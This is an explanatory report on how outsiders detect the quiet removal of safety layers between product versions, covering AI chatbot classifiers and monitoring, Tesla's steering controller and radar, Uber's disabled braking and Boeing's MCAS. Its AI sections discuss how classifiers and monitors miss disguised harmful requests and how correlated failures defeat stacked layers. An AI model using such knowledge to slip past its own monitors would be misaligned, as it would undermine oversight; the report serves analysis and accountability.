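# Detecting the Quiet Removal of Safeguards Across Successive AI Product Versions

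## What removing a safeguard means and why it is hard to see

Many products that can injure people have several protections against the same danger. A car may have two brake circuits, either of which can stop it. An airliner's software may compare two sensors before it moves a control surface. A company that runs an AI chatbot may train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and also run a second program that checks the answer before the user sees it. Engineers call this defence in depth. Makers revise such products often, and a revision can remove one protection without changing anything the customer sees. In cars, aircraft software and, more recently, AI, people outside the company have had to work out for themselves that a protection was gone, and then whether its removal mattered.

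In this report, a safeguard is any part, software check, trained behaviour, setting or binding promise meant to prevent harm from a product. When several safeguards address the same hazard, each is a safety layer. Redundancy means having more safety layers than normal operation needs, so one can fail without harm. A regression is a measured drop in safety from an earlier version to a later one. Quiet removal is taking away or weakening a safeguard without telling the people who rely on it. To show either, an investigator needs a baseline, which is a record of the earlier version's safeguards and test results.

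### The layers of an AI chat product

Developers can build in protection before training by removing dangerous material from the data, such as virology papers that would help someone make a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, rates this filtering as promising but expensive and error-prone, and apparently better at limiting broad domains of knowledge than narrow behaviours. Filtering also works well with other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models that anyone can download, combined it with a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous requests. Together, the two safeguards made the models robust to attacks that prime a model with examples of compliance.

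Trained refusals are the next safeguard. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes how the company trains its models to refuse requests for operational help with violence while still discussing violence as history or news. OpenAI then gives the trained model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede every conversation and that users do not normally see.

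Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read the user's message, the model's answer or both, and flag harmful content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company uses them with its Claude models. Several run at once, each checking for one type of harm. When one flags something, the system can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or stop the reply.

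Account monitoring looks at behaviour over a longer period, since a message that looks innocent alone may look different after fifty others. OpenAI uses classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then review what these tools flag and may ban the account or, if the danger to others seems imminent and credible, call the police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people cannot review every answer in a chat service with millions of users. Reviewers therefore see only what an earlier layer has flagged. If that layer weakens, they receive fewer cases and cannot tell why from the cases they see.

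The last layer is published policy. A usage policy gives the company grounds to ban a customer, and a frontier safety policy sets out how the company will test and safeguard its most capable models. Either policy gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and can stop a bad release if it is binding, but neither directly blocks harmful answers.

Data filtering and trained refusals are built into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so a developer can change them only by training again. The other layers sit outside the model, and the company can change them in an afternoon while keeping the same product name. Anthropic, for example, sells one set of weights as two products. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable goes to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos goes to vetted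 customers with some of those safeguards relaxed. A customer who knows which model a product runs on therefore still knows little about the layers around it.

A regulator may know more than the public. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, commits signatories to give the EU's AI Office a description of all the safety mitigations they have put in place against large-scale risks, the differences in mitigations between model versions, and the system prompt. Companies are allowed to send this information through a secure channel, so the most complete baseline may be one the public cannot read.

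### Six forms of removal

Taking a layer out is only the crudest way to lose it.

| Form | What the maker does | Example in a chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Takes the layer out | The company stops running its output classifier |
| Switching off by default | Keeps the layer but leaves customers to turn it on | Developers must now enable a content filter themselves |
| Narrowing | Keeps the layer but covers fewer cases | The classifier ignores one kind of hacking request |
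| Loosening a threshold | Covers the same cases but demands stronger evidence before acting | The classifier blocks at a 90% estimated chance of harm, where it used to block at 70% |
| Replacement by something weaker | Puts a lesser safeguard in the same place | A small model takes over checks that a larger one did |
| Withdrawal of a promise | Drops a published commitment and leaves the technology alone | The safety policy no longer requires a test before release |

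An outsider who works from a list of features will catch deletion but may miss the rest, because a product with a narrowed classifier still has a classifier. Sometimes the maker discloses the narrowing and gives a reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that the newer model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer. It is still barred from doing so in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that attackers more often work from. A loosened threshold is harder to find because only an internal number changes. A withdrawn promise is easy to find, at least for anyone who kept the old text, but withdrawing it has no effect until the company wants to do something the promise would have prevented.

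Outside observers often cannot tell the forms apart. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on Fable 5, which hand a query to a less capable model when they fire. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these handovers fell by about 85%, with no change of model. A narrower scope, a looser threshold or a more accurate classifier could each cause a drop of that size, so observers cannot identify the cause from the number of interventions alone.

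### Three claims that need separate proof

Complaints about a new version tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a safeguard is gone, that safety fell, and that the maker hid it. Comparing parts, settings or documents can show that a safeguard is gone. Showing that safety fell requires measuring the whole product, because another layer may compensate for the missing safeguard. Proving concealment requires establishing what the maker knew and what it told the people who rely on the product.

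Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows that a company can narrow a safeguard without hiding the change or clearly making its product less safe. Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, may search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do for general users. Anthropic disclosed this change in the opening summary of the system card. Whether safety fell is less clear. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The regression on single requests concerned how the model itself responds and had no evident connection with the narrowed cybersecurity safeguard.

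One layer can also make up for a loss in another. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's own chat site, largely fixed them. Visitors to that site may have lost almost no protection. But a business that reaches the model through an endpoint (the address at which a company serves a named model to other people's software) writes its own system prompt, so it gets the regressions without those updates.

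Anyone who claims that safety fell also has to name a hazard. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critical commentary, quotes Anthropic on a new restriction that makes Claude less useful for building rival frontier models. Anthropic's stated reason is the risk of speeding up AI development as a whole. Interconnects calls this the damaging part of the company's safety story. If Anthropic dropped the restriction, someone worried about an AI race would say a safeguard had been removed, while a researcher who wants help with a training pipeline would think the product had been fixed.

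Disclosure can also be partial. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "improved our safeguards", by which the company meant that users would trigger them less often. That may well be an improvement if the lost interventions were mistakes. But a customer who read only that phrase, and not the roughly 200-page system card, would be unlikely to guess that the model now does something it used to refuse.

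### What a layer is worth

Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmful requests. The model wrongly answers 2% of them, producing 20,000 bad answers. An output classifier checks those answers and misses 5%, so 1,000 reach users. Removing the classifier would let all 20,000 reach users.

Now suppose the two layers tend to fail on the same requests. The model still gives 20,000 bad answers, but mostly to well-disguised requests, and the classifier misses half of these answers because the disguise works on it too.

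| | Classifier misses | Harmful answers with classifier | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 times |
| Correlated failures | 50% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 times |

If the model gives harmful responses to a share *p* of harmful requests and the classifier misses a share *m* of those responses, the harmful-response rate is *p* × *m*. Removing the classifier raises the rate to *p*, which is an increase by a factor of 1/*m* regardless of *p*. However, *m* is the classifier's miss rate on the harmful responses this model produces, which may differ from its miss rate on a standard test. A company could truthfully report that its classifier catches 95% of harmful text in a standard test, even if it catches only half of the model's harmful responses.

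A common-cause failure is a single fault or input that defeats several layers at once, and the more often it happens, the less protection redundant layers add. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the layers' miss rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares the extremes for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

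Real systems can fall near either end. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Losing one of those judges would therefore about double the misses, much as in the second row of the table. A fixed-rule check and an AI judge, by contrast, were close to independent. Yang's test cases did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks, so these figures apply only to ordinary dangerous actions.

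The effect of removing a layer depends on how much it caught that the other layers missed, so losing a crude layer may do more harm than losing one that looked impressive on its own. Someone who tests the bare model, without the classifier around it, will measure 2% both before and after the classifier is removed, and will report no regression.

### Why users notice nothing

Even with twenty thousand harmful answers, no user could detect the classifier's removal from personal experience. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a typical user sends ten requests a day. If failures are independent, that user would get a harmful answer about once every 270 years with the classifier and about once every 14 years without it. If failures are correlated, removing the classifier shortens the wait from about 27 years to the same 14.

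Even these averages overstate the user's chances of noticing, because harmful requests are not spread evenly across users. Many come from people who wanted the harmful answer and have no reason to complain about getting it. Others come from people in distress, who may not recognise a bad answer as a fault. Someone who deliberately sent 100 harmful prompts after the company removed the classifier would still have about a 13% chance of seeing no bad answers. Only the company has the logs needed to count them all.

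When a safeguard is removed, users notice that the system refuses fewer innocent questions, and replies may come faster. Anthropic expected its August change to spare people interruptions when they asked about lab results or symptoms. A removal that exposed someone to more danger could feel the same to users.

### Why makers take layers out

Some reasons for removing a safeguard are mundane. Every classifier needs computing power. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers had to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while limiting both computing overhead and enforcement against harmless content. An output check that must finish before the user sees any text also delays the reply. In manufacturing, a part may be unavailable, as when Tesla left the second steering controller out of some cars during a chip shortage.

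False alarms are the reason AI companies most readily give for removing a safeguard. When Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5, it conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding work. Complaints about false alarms soon become a competitive problem. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, and argue that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it.

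A layer that rarely catches anything real can still be useful, though people inside a company can easily miss this. Suppose a product receives a billion requests, of which a million are harmful, and the model fails on 2% of the harmful ones, as before. The output classifier then has 20,000 bad answers to find and catches 19,000. If it also flags one harmless exchange in a thousand, it raises about a million false alarms. A manager who samples the log will find that about 98% of the alarms were mistakes, and may conclude that the trained refusals are preventing all the harm, even though the classifier stops 19 of every 20 harmful answers that the model lets through.

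Cost is a well-documented motive in some hardware cases, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it motivated a change to an AI model. Companies say in general terms that safeguards use computing power, which shows that cost pressure exists but not that it led to any particular change. The public record is probably skewed as well, because a company benefits from announcing fewer false alarms but not from announcing that it wanted a smaller computing bill.

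A safeguard can also be removed without anyone deciding to reduce safety. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, made this argument about industrial accidents in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Drawing on court reports from disasters including the Bhopal gas leak and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, he concluded that organisations under competitive pressure had moved step by step towards the edge of what was safe, and that the accidents were not a chance coincidence of independent failures. In the ferry case, a shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads, the operator took too many passengers, and managers moved the ship to a different port under time pressure. People in separate departments each saved a little money or time, and none of them could see the state of all the defences at once.

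Redundancy makes this drift easier. Rasmussen observed that in a system with several defences, breaching one has "no immediate, visible effect", so nobody learns from it, and that when cost pressure dominates, the defences are likely to decay over time. Rasmussen worked backwards from catastrophes, so the analysis explains how such decay happens but not how often it happens without an accident. The mechanism still applies fairly well to a chatbot. Suppose one team loosens the classifier to reduce false alarms, and its miss rate rises from 5% to 10%. Another team trains the model to refuse less, and the share of harmful requests it answers rises from 2% to 4%. Each team counts on the other's layer, and the number of harmful answers per million harmful requests rises from 1,000 to 4,000.

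## How outsiders learned that cars had lost backup parts

Few people have a reason to look for a car part that does nothing until another part fails, though a missing part should be easier to find than a loosened classifier because a mechanic can open the car and look. In 2021 Tesla stopped fitting a second steering controller to some of its cars and a radar to others. Uber had switched off the factory-fitted automatic emergency braking in its test cars before one killed a pedestrian in 2018. Outsiders worked out what had been removed or disabled, and whether it mattered, from leaked messages, a government website and crash investigations.

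### Tesla's second steering controller

In a Tesla Model 3 or Model Y, an electronic control unit in the steering rack converts turns of the steering wheel into movement of the road wheels, according to Pandaily's *Tesla China Responds to Rumors It Cut Steering Component From Some Cars*. The rack held two of these units, one as a backup. In late 2021, Tesla left one out of some cars built in China because chips were scarce worldwide and it wanted to meet its quarterly sales goals.

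Tesla did not tell buyers about the change. The US broadcaster CNBC first reported it in February 2022, relying on two employees and internal correspondence. According to Euronews's (2022) summary of that report, the change already affected tens of thousands of cars going to customers in China, Australia, Britain, Germany and other parts of Europe.

CNBC reported that Tesla considered the second unit a redundant backup that level 2 driver assistance did not need. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver is therefore supposed to be the backup if a controller fails. At level 3, the car monitors the road in some conditions and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, so they might not have a hand on the wheel when a controller fails.

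That is a reasonable argument about the car as Tesla sold it, but a weaker argument for not disclosing the missing part. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised that existing cars would become driverless through software alone. Autoblog pointed out that affected cars would now need the part fitted before they could reach level 3. It added that Ford and General Motors had also left out components during the shortage and had said so publicly.

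CNBC consulted two industry analysts. Richard Wallace of HWA Analytics thought a maker might leave out a truly redundant unit. Phil Amsrud of IHS Markit said that going from two chips to one can make a system simpler and sometimes better, but that the maker would "need to do a lot of validation". Neither cited tests of the affected cars, and no outside comparison of cars with one and two units appears to be public. When the Chinese outlet ThePaper asked Tesla about the report, customer service replied that every car the company delivers must meet national regulations, but a car could meet them even after losing its backup.

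Accident statistics would be little help. If a steering controller failed in one car in 100,000 each year, 50,000 cars with a single unit would have an average of one failure every two years, and an alert driver might well prevent a crash. CNBC's sources gave good evidence that Tesla had removed the part and had chosen not to say so, but it is still unknown whether safety fell by a measurable amount.

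### Tesla's radar

Tesla announced that it was removing radar, so the dispute was about what the cars could still do without it. Forward radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects. Sun glare does not affect it, and radio waves pass through fog and dust better than light does. Until 2021, the Model 3 and Model Y used both radar and cameras. In late April that year, Tesla began building them without radar for the North American market. Software in these cars estimated distance and speed from camera images alone, a system the company called Tesla Vision.

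Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* quotes messages in which Musk defended removing radar. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than useful signal, and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk did not answer that point. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Electrek has long criticised the decision, but Musk's messages show that he and his critics disagreed mainly about the quality of the available radar.

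Tesla warned buyers on its website that some features might be "temporarily limited or inactive". It mentioned limits on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, but gave no full list. Tesla also briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, on its production changes. For cars built on or after 27 April 2021, NHTSA then removed the check marks on its website for forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two kinds of automatic emergency braking.

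Krisher (2021) reported in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* that other raters followed within a month of that build date. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, withdrew Top Pick status from the affected cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, said it would also withdraw its highest award, but only from cars without radar.

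Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* explains that NHTSA gives such a feature a check mark only if the agency has verified the technology itself or the maker reports that it meets the agency's performance criteria. NHTSA had neither for the new system, so a missing check mark did not mean that a car would fail to brake. Consumer Reports asked Tesla whether it had delivered any cars without working collision warning or emergency braking. Tesla did not answer, so buyers in those weeks could not tell whether the safeguards were untested or missing.

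About a month later, the IIHS tested a Model 3 with Tesla Vision. The car earned the top rating for avoiding or softening a collision with another vehicle and the second-highest for pedestrians. An earlier Model 3 with radar had earned the same ratings. The IIHS restored its award and Consumer Reports restored its Top Pick, but only for the Model 3, because the IIHS had not yet tested the Model Y. NHTSA's website still listed collision warning and automatic braking as unavailable that day.

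A car's build date soon stopped being a reliable way to tell whether it used radar. Teslarati reported that owners who joined the trial of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software found that their cars had stopped using their installed radar. One owner learned this from an email saying that the car was "running on Tesla Vision". A mechanic who inspected that car would still have found the radar in place. An earlier software update had also removed a safeguard temporarily. Consumer Reports recalls that some Tesla owners lost automatic emergency braking for more than a day after an update in 2018.

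### What a braking test leaves out

The IIHS found that the camera car braked about as well as the radar car when a vehicle or pedestrian was ahead. This is good evidence that removing radar had not ruined emergency braking. But the results Consumer Reports described did not cover glare, fog or airborne dust, where a second kind of sensor should matter most.

Two cars can get similar test scores when the view is clear and very different scores when it is poor. To use invented numbers, suppose cameras miss an obstacle in 1% of runs when the view is clear and in 40% when the sun is in the lens. Suppose also that radar misses it in 10% of runs in both conditions, that the two sensors fail independently, and that the car brakes if either detects the obstacle.

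| Condition | Misses with cameras and radar | Misses with cameras alone | Chance of passing ten runs with both | Chance with cameras alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| Glare | 4% | 40% | 66% | Under 1% |

Removing radar makes misses ten times as common in both conditions. But in the clear-view test, the camera-only car would still get a perfect score nine times out of ten, so a tester would probably report no difference.

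Tesla's real radar may have helped much less than this. Software that receives conflicting signals has to choose which sensor to use, and if it often discards the radar data, the radar adds little. Krisher notes that Tesla's Autopilot had trouble detecting fixed objects, and that cars using it had hit parked police cars and fire engines. Those crashes happened before Tesla dropped radar, so the earlier version was an imperfect baseline. Only a test of both cars in glare and fog would show how much protection the radar had added.

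The IIHS also rated emergency braking, which can act while a person is driving. When the car is driving itself under supervision, it also has to recognise that its cameras can no longer see and warn the driver early enough to take over. A car that brakes well for a clearly visible obstacle can still fail to detect that loss of vision or warn the driver in time.

### The low-visibility investigation

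Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for a system that drives the car while a person supervises. In mid-2021, as Tesla moved away from using radar as a safety layer, it added another layer that NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver. NHTSA is now investigating whether it works.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, having identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD consistently either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately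 before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

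NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a second summary with the same title, opened the engineering analysis. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage, and adds six recent incidents to examine. The crashes justify an investigation, but calculating how much safety Tesla lost by removing radar would also require the number of miles FSD drove in poor visibility and a comparable record for cars with radar. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the count of nine may be too low.

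### The letter of 2 July 2026

NHTSA has since asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, several of which effectively ask for a baseline. The agency asks Tesla to describe each sensor's role in every version of FSD's detection strategy from 2020 to 2026. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how many miles Tesla's cars have driven each month in each driving mode.

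Request 4 concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone, and wants the communications, test records and safety assessments behind it. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. That is plausible, but the document could also be an account of a few incidents, or an argument that other engineers rebutted.

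Request 5 may be more useful to anyone comparing versions. NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use the word "regressions" as a performance metric. It asks how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and what comparisons exist across versions or configurations. The definition matters because Tesla may count something other than a loss of safety as a regression. NHTSA also asks for any testing in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 switch to cameras. If Tesla did compare camera and radar versions in fog, the results could answer much of what the IIHS test left open.

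The letter also made a smaller weakening more widely known. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Request 14 covers the reasons for the change and whether Tesla studied its effect on drivers' ability to respond. A driver looking away from the screen might have heard the chime but would miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore frequent alarms, but it has not published one.

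In request 16, NHTSA asks about updates meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any trade-off with missed hazards. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking on the day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The closure is some reassurance about needless braking, but it has no bearing on whether the cars fail to detect fog.

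Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and failing to respond could bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million. After Tesla said it needed six more weeks to locate and compile the material, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and "regressions". As of early December 2026, no substantive answer appears to be public, and there is no sign that NHTSA has closed the case or obtained a recall.

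### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and Volvo's brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's system did not replace the lost protection. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency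 before braking, and relied on the human operator to step in.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in late 2017. The remaining operator was looking at a phone just before the crash, and a second person might have noticed. Arizona did not require companies testing automated cars to submit a safety plan, so no state official had to assess either change beforehand. Federal law restricts businesses from disabling required safety equipment, but no federal standard required automatic braking in 2018.

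Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its factory automatic braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and a simulation is weaker evidence than a track test, but this one directly addressed the hazard that killed her. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and arranged for Volvo's braking to stay on during automated driving.

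### How well each detection route works

The seven routes differ in what they can prove and how long they take. Parts records are included because they could have exposed the missing steering controller, although there is no public account of anyone using them that way.

| Route | What it can establish | Delay in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | That a part is gone, why, and whether the maker chose silence | One to four months for the steering controller |
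| Regulator briefing | That a design changed and that test results are missing | About a month for radar |
| Build date | Which cars lack a part, unless software also changed | None, once someone publishes the cut-off |
| Parts records | Whether a particular car has the part | As long as it takes someone to check |
| Independent test | Performance in the conditions tested | About two months for radar |
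| Crash reports and investigations | That people came to harm, and sometimes how | Seven months for Tesla to report the fatal FSD crash; over a year for the NTSB's full report |
| Compelled documents | What the maker measured and knew | Five years from the radar change to the letter, with answers still not public |

A leak is the only fast way for outsiders to learn why a company removed a part, but it depends on an employee who knows about the removal and objects to it. CNBC's report was stronger than a single anonymous complaint because internal correspondence supported the employees' accounts. A mechanic could then have checked the report by opening steering racks made before and after the change, but without the leak, nobody outside Tesla would have known which of a car's thousands of parts to examine.

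The briefing on radar became useful to the public because of how NHTSA kept its list. When the agency lacked evidence for the new design, it withdrew its check marks instead of carrying over the old car's results. That gave the raters a reason to act and Tesla a commercial reason to want a retest. If NHTSA had left the check marks in place until someone proved a fault, buyers would have seen no change.

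Crash reports depend on the maker noticing the crash and filing on time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. The rules require reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. The agency had preliminary information that faulty communication with modules in the cars might explain some of the delay, so it may not have been deliberate. Whatever the cause, late reports can make a new software version look safer to outsiders than the last one, because its crashes have not yet been reported.

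Documents a company is compelled to hand over are the strongest evidence of what it knew, but the public may never read them. Within three weeks of opening the visibility case, NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). With its reply, Tesla filed a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), asking the agency to keep the marked material secret permanently. Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own cars, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The material included Tesla's internal analysis of how effective FSD is, which outsiders would most want to compare across versions.

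NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that a later answer has no public version at all. In November 2026, Tesla's public answer to NHTSA's 21 questions about the Cybercab, a new model, also contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Outsiders can still learn something from the questions, which NHTSA publishes. For example, the title "Radar Saves Us" first appeared in public when the agency quoted it in a request for more documents, according to Electrek.

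## Aircraft software whose later version was less protected

Inspecting software means reading its code or specifications, and outsiders rarely have either. In aviation, a government agency is supposed to do this for them. Manufacturers need its approval before new flight-control software carries passengers, and again when they change it. Even so, a revision during the Boeing 737 MAX's development dropped a condition that had kept one program from acting on a single false reading, and 346 people died in two crashes. On the Airbus A320, an update left a flight-control computer vulnerable to data corruption by radiation, and airlines had to go back to the previous version. The Boeing records show fairly clearly that a safeguard was removed, but the Airbus update may not have removed one.

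### What MCAS did and how Boeing revised it

In 2011, under pressure from a new Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737. The aircraft sits low, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one tight, fast test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, although US rules require it to change smoothly. Boeing responded by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

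In the first design, MCAS acted only if the angle of attack and the G-force (the load that people on board feel in a hard turn) were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. These details appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and are openly critical of Boeing, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quote many of them.

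Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the G-force is not high and the first design would have stayed inactive. On 30 March 2016, about a year before certification, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that could activate at low speed and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the first design could. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, which summarises New York Times reporting, the original design had used accelerometers as well as angle-of-attack readings to prevent false activation, but the revised one relied mainly on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

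The G-force condition protected the first design of MCAS because a faulty angle sensor could not satisfy it. In December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". This suggests that MCAS already read only one angle sensor at a time, so the redesign probably did not remove a second one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000, and that the aircraft has a one in 1,000 chance of high G-force while the fault lasts. The first design would then activate wrongly on one flight in 100 million, and the later design on one in 100,000.

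Boeing's engineers may never have listed the G-force condition as a safeguard. It also identified the manoeuvre in which MCAS was needed, so when they wanted MCAS to help at low speed, the condition prevented it. They were trying to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall, which is itself a safety aim. The records might therefore describe the change only as added protection, and a search for decisions to reduce protection could miss it.

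Boeing had already built a better-protected version of the software for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on its 767. Together, the House committee's comparison and the later repair give four designs to compare.

| Version | What had to agree before MCAS acted | How far it could push the nose down |
|---|---|---|
| KC-46 tanker | At least two angle sensors fed the system | Limited movement, once per activation |
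| First MAX design | High angle of attack and high G-force | 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement |
| MAX as certified | Nothing beyond one angle sensor | 2.5 degrees, and it could repeat |
| MAX after the repair | Both angle sensors | Once per high-angle event, with a limit that leaves the pilot in control |

A tanker pilot could also deactivate MCAS by pulling back on the stick, while a MAX pilot had to recognise a runaway stabilizer and work through a procedure. The tanker is an imperfect baseline because it is a different aircraft with a different mission, but it shows that Boeing knew how to build MCAS with more than one angle sensor.

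### How the change escaped notice

Boeing had reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous long before the 2016 redesign. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabilizer, which was technically accurate. The plan made a later change to MCAS less likely to attract attention, although it cannot have been an attempt to hide the redesign, which was still three years away.

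On the morning of 30 March 2016, about three hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, asking to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and airline pilots lost the description of MCAS. The committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot knew about the redesign either, so the timing alone does not prove deception.

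By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Documents about MCAS belonged to two plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the automatic flight system. The agency at first kept the right to approve the safety analysis in each, then delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last months before certification. The project produced 88 issue papers on particular features of the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that neither the certification plans nor a preliminary safety assessment described the system's wider role at low speed.

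Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had seen the revised MCAS operate during flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the change. However, a regulator can be told of a change in a briefing and still approve a safety analysis that omits it. After the first crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances", so a search for broken rules would have missed the problem.

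AVweb's report that Boeing did not tell its own test pilots about the revisions cannot be true of all of them. In June 2016, during a low-speed manoeuvre, one test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its attitude). An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

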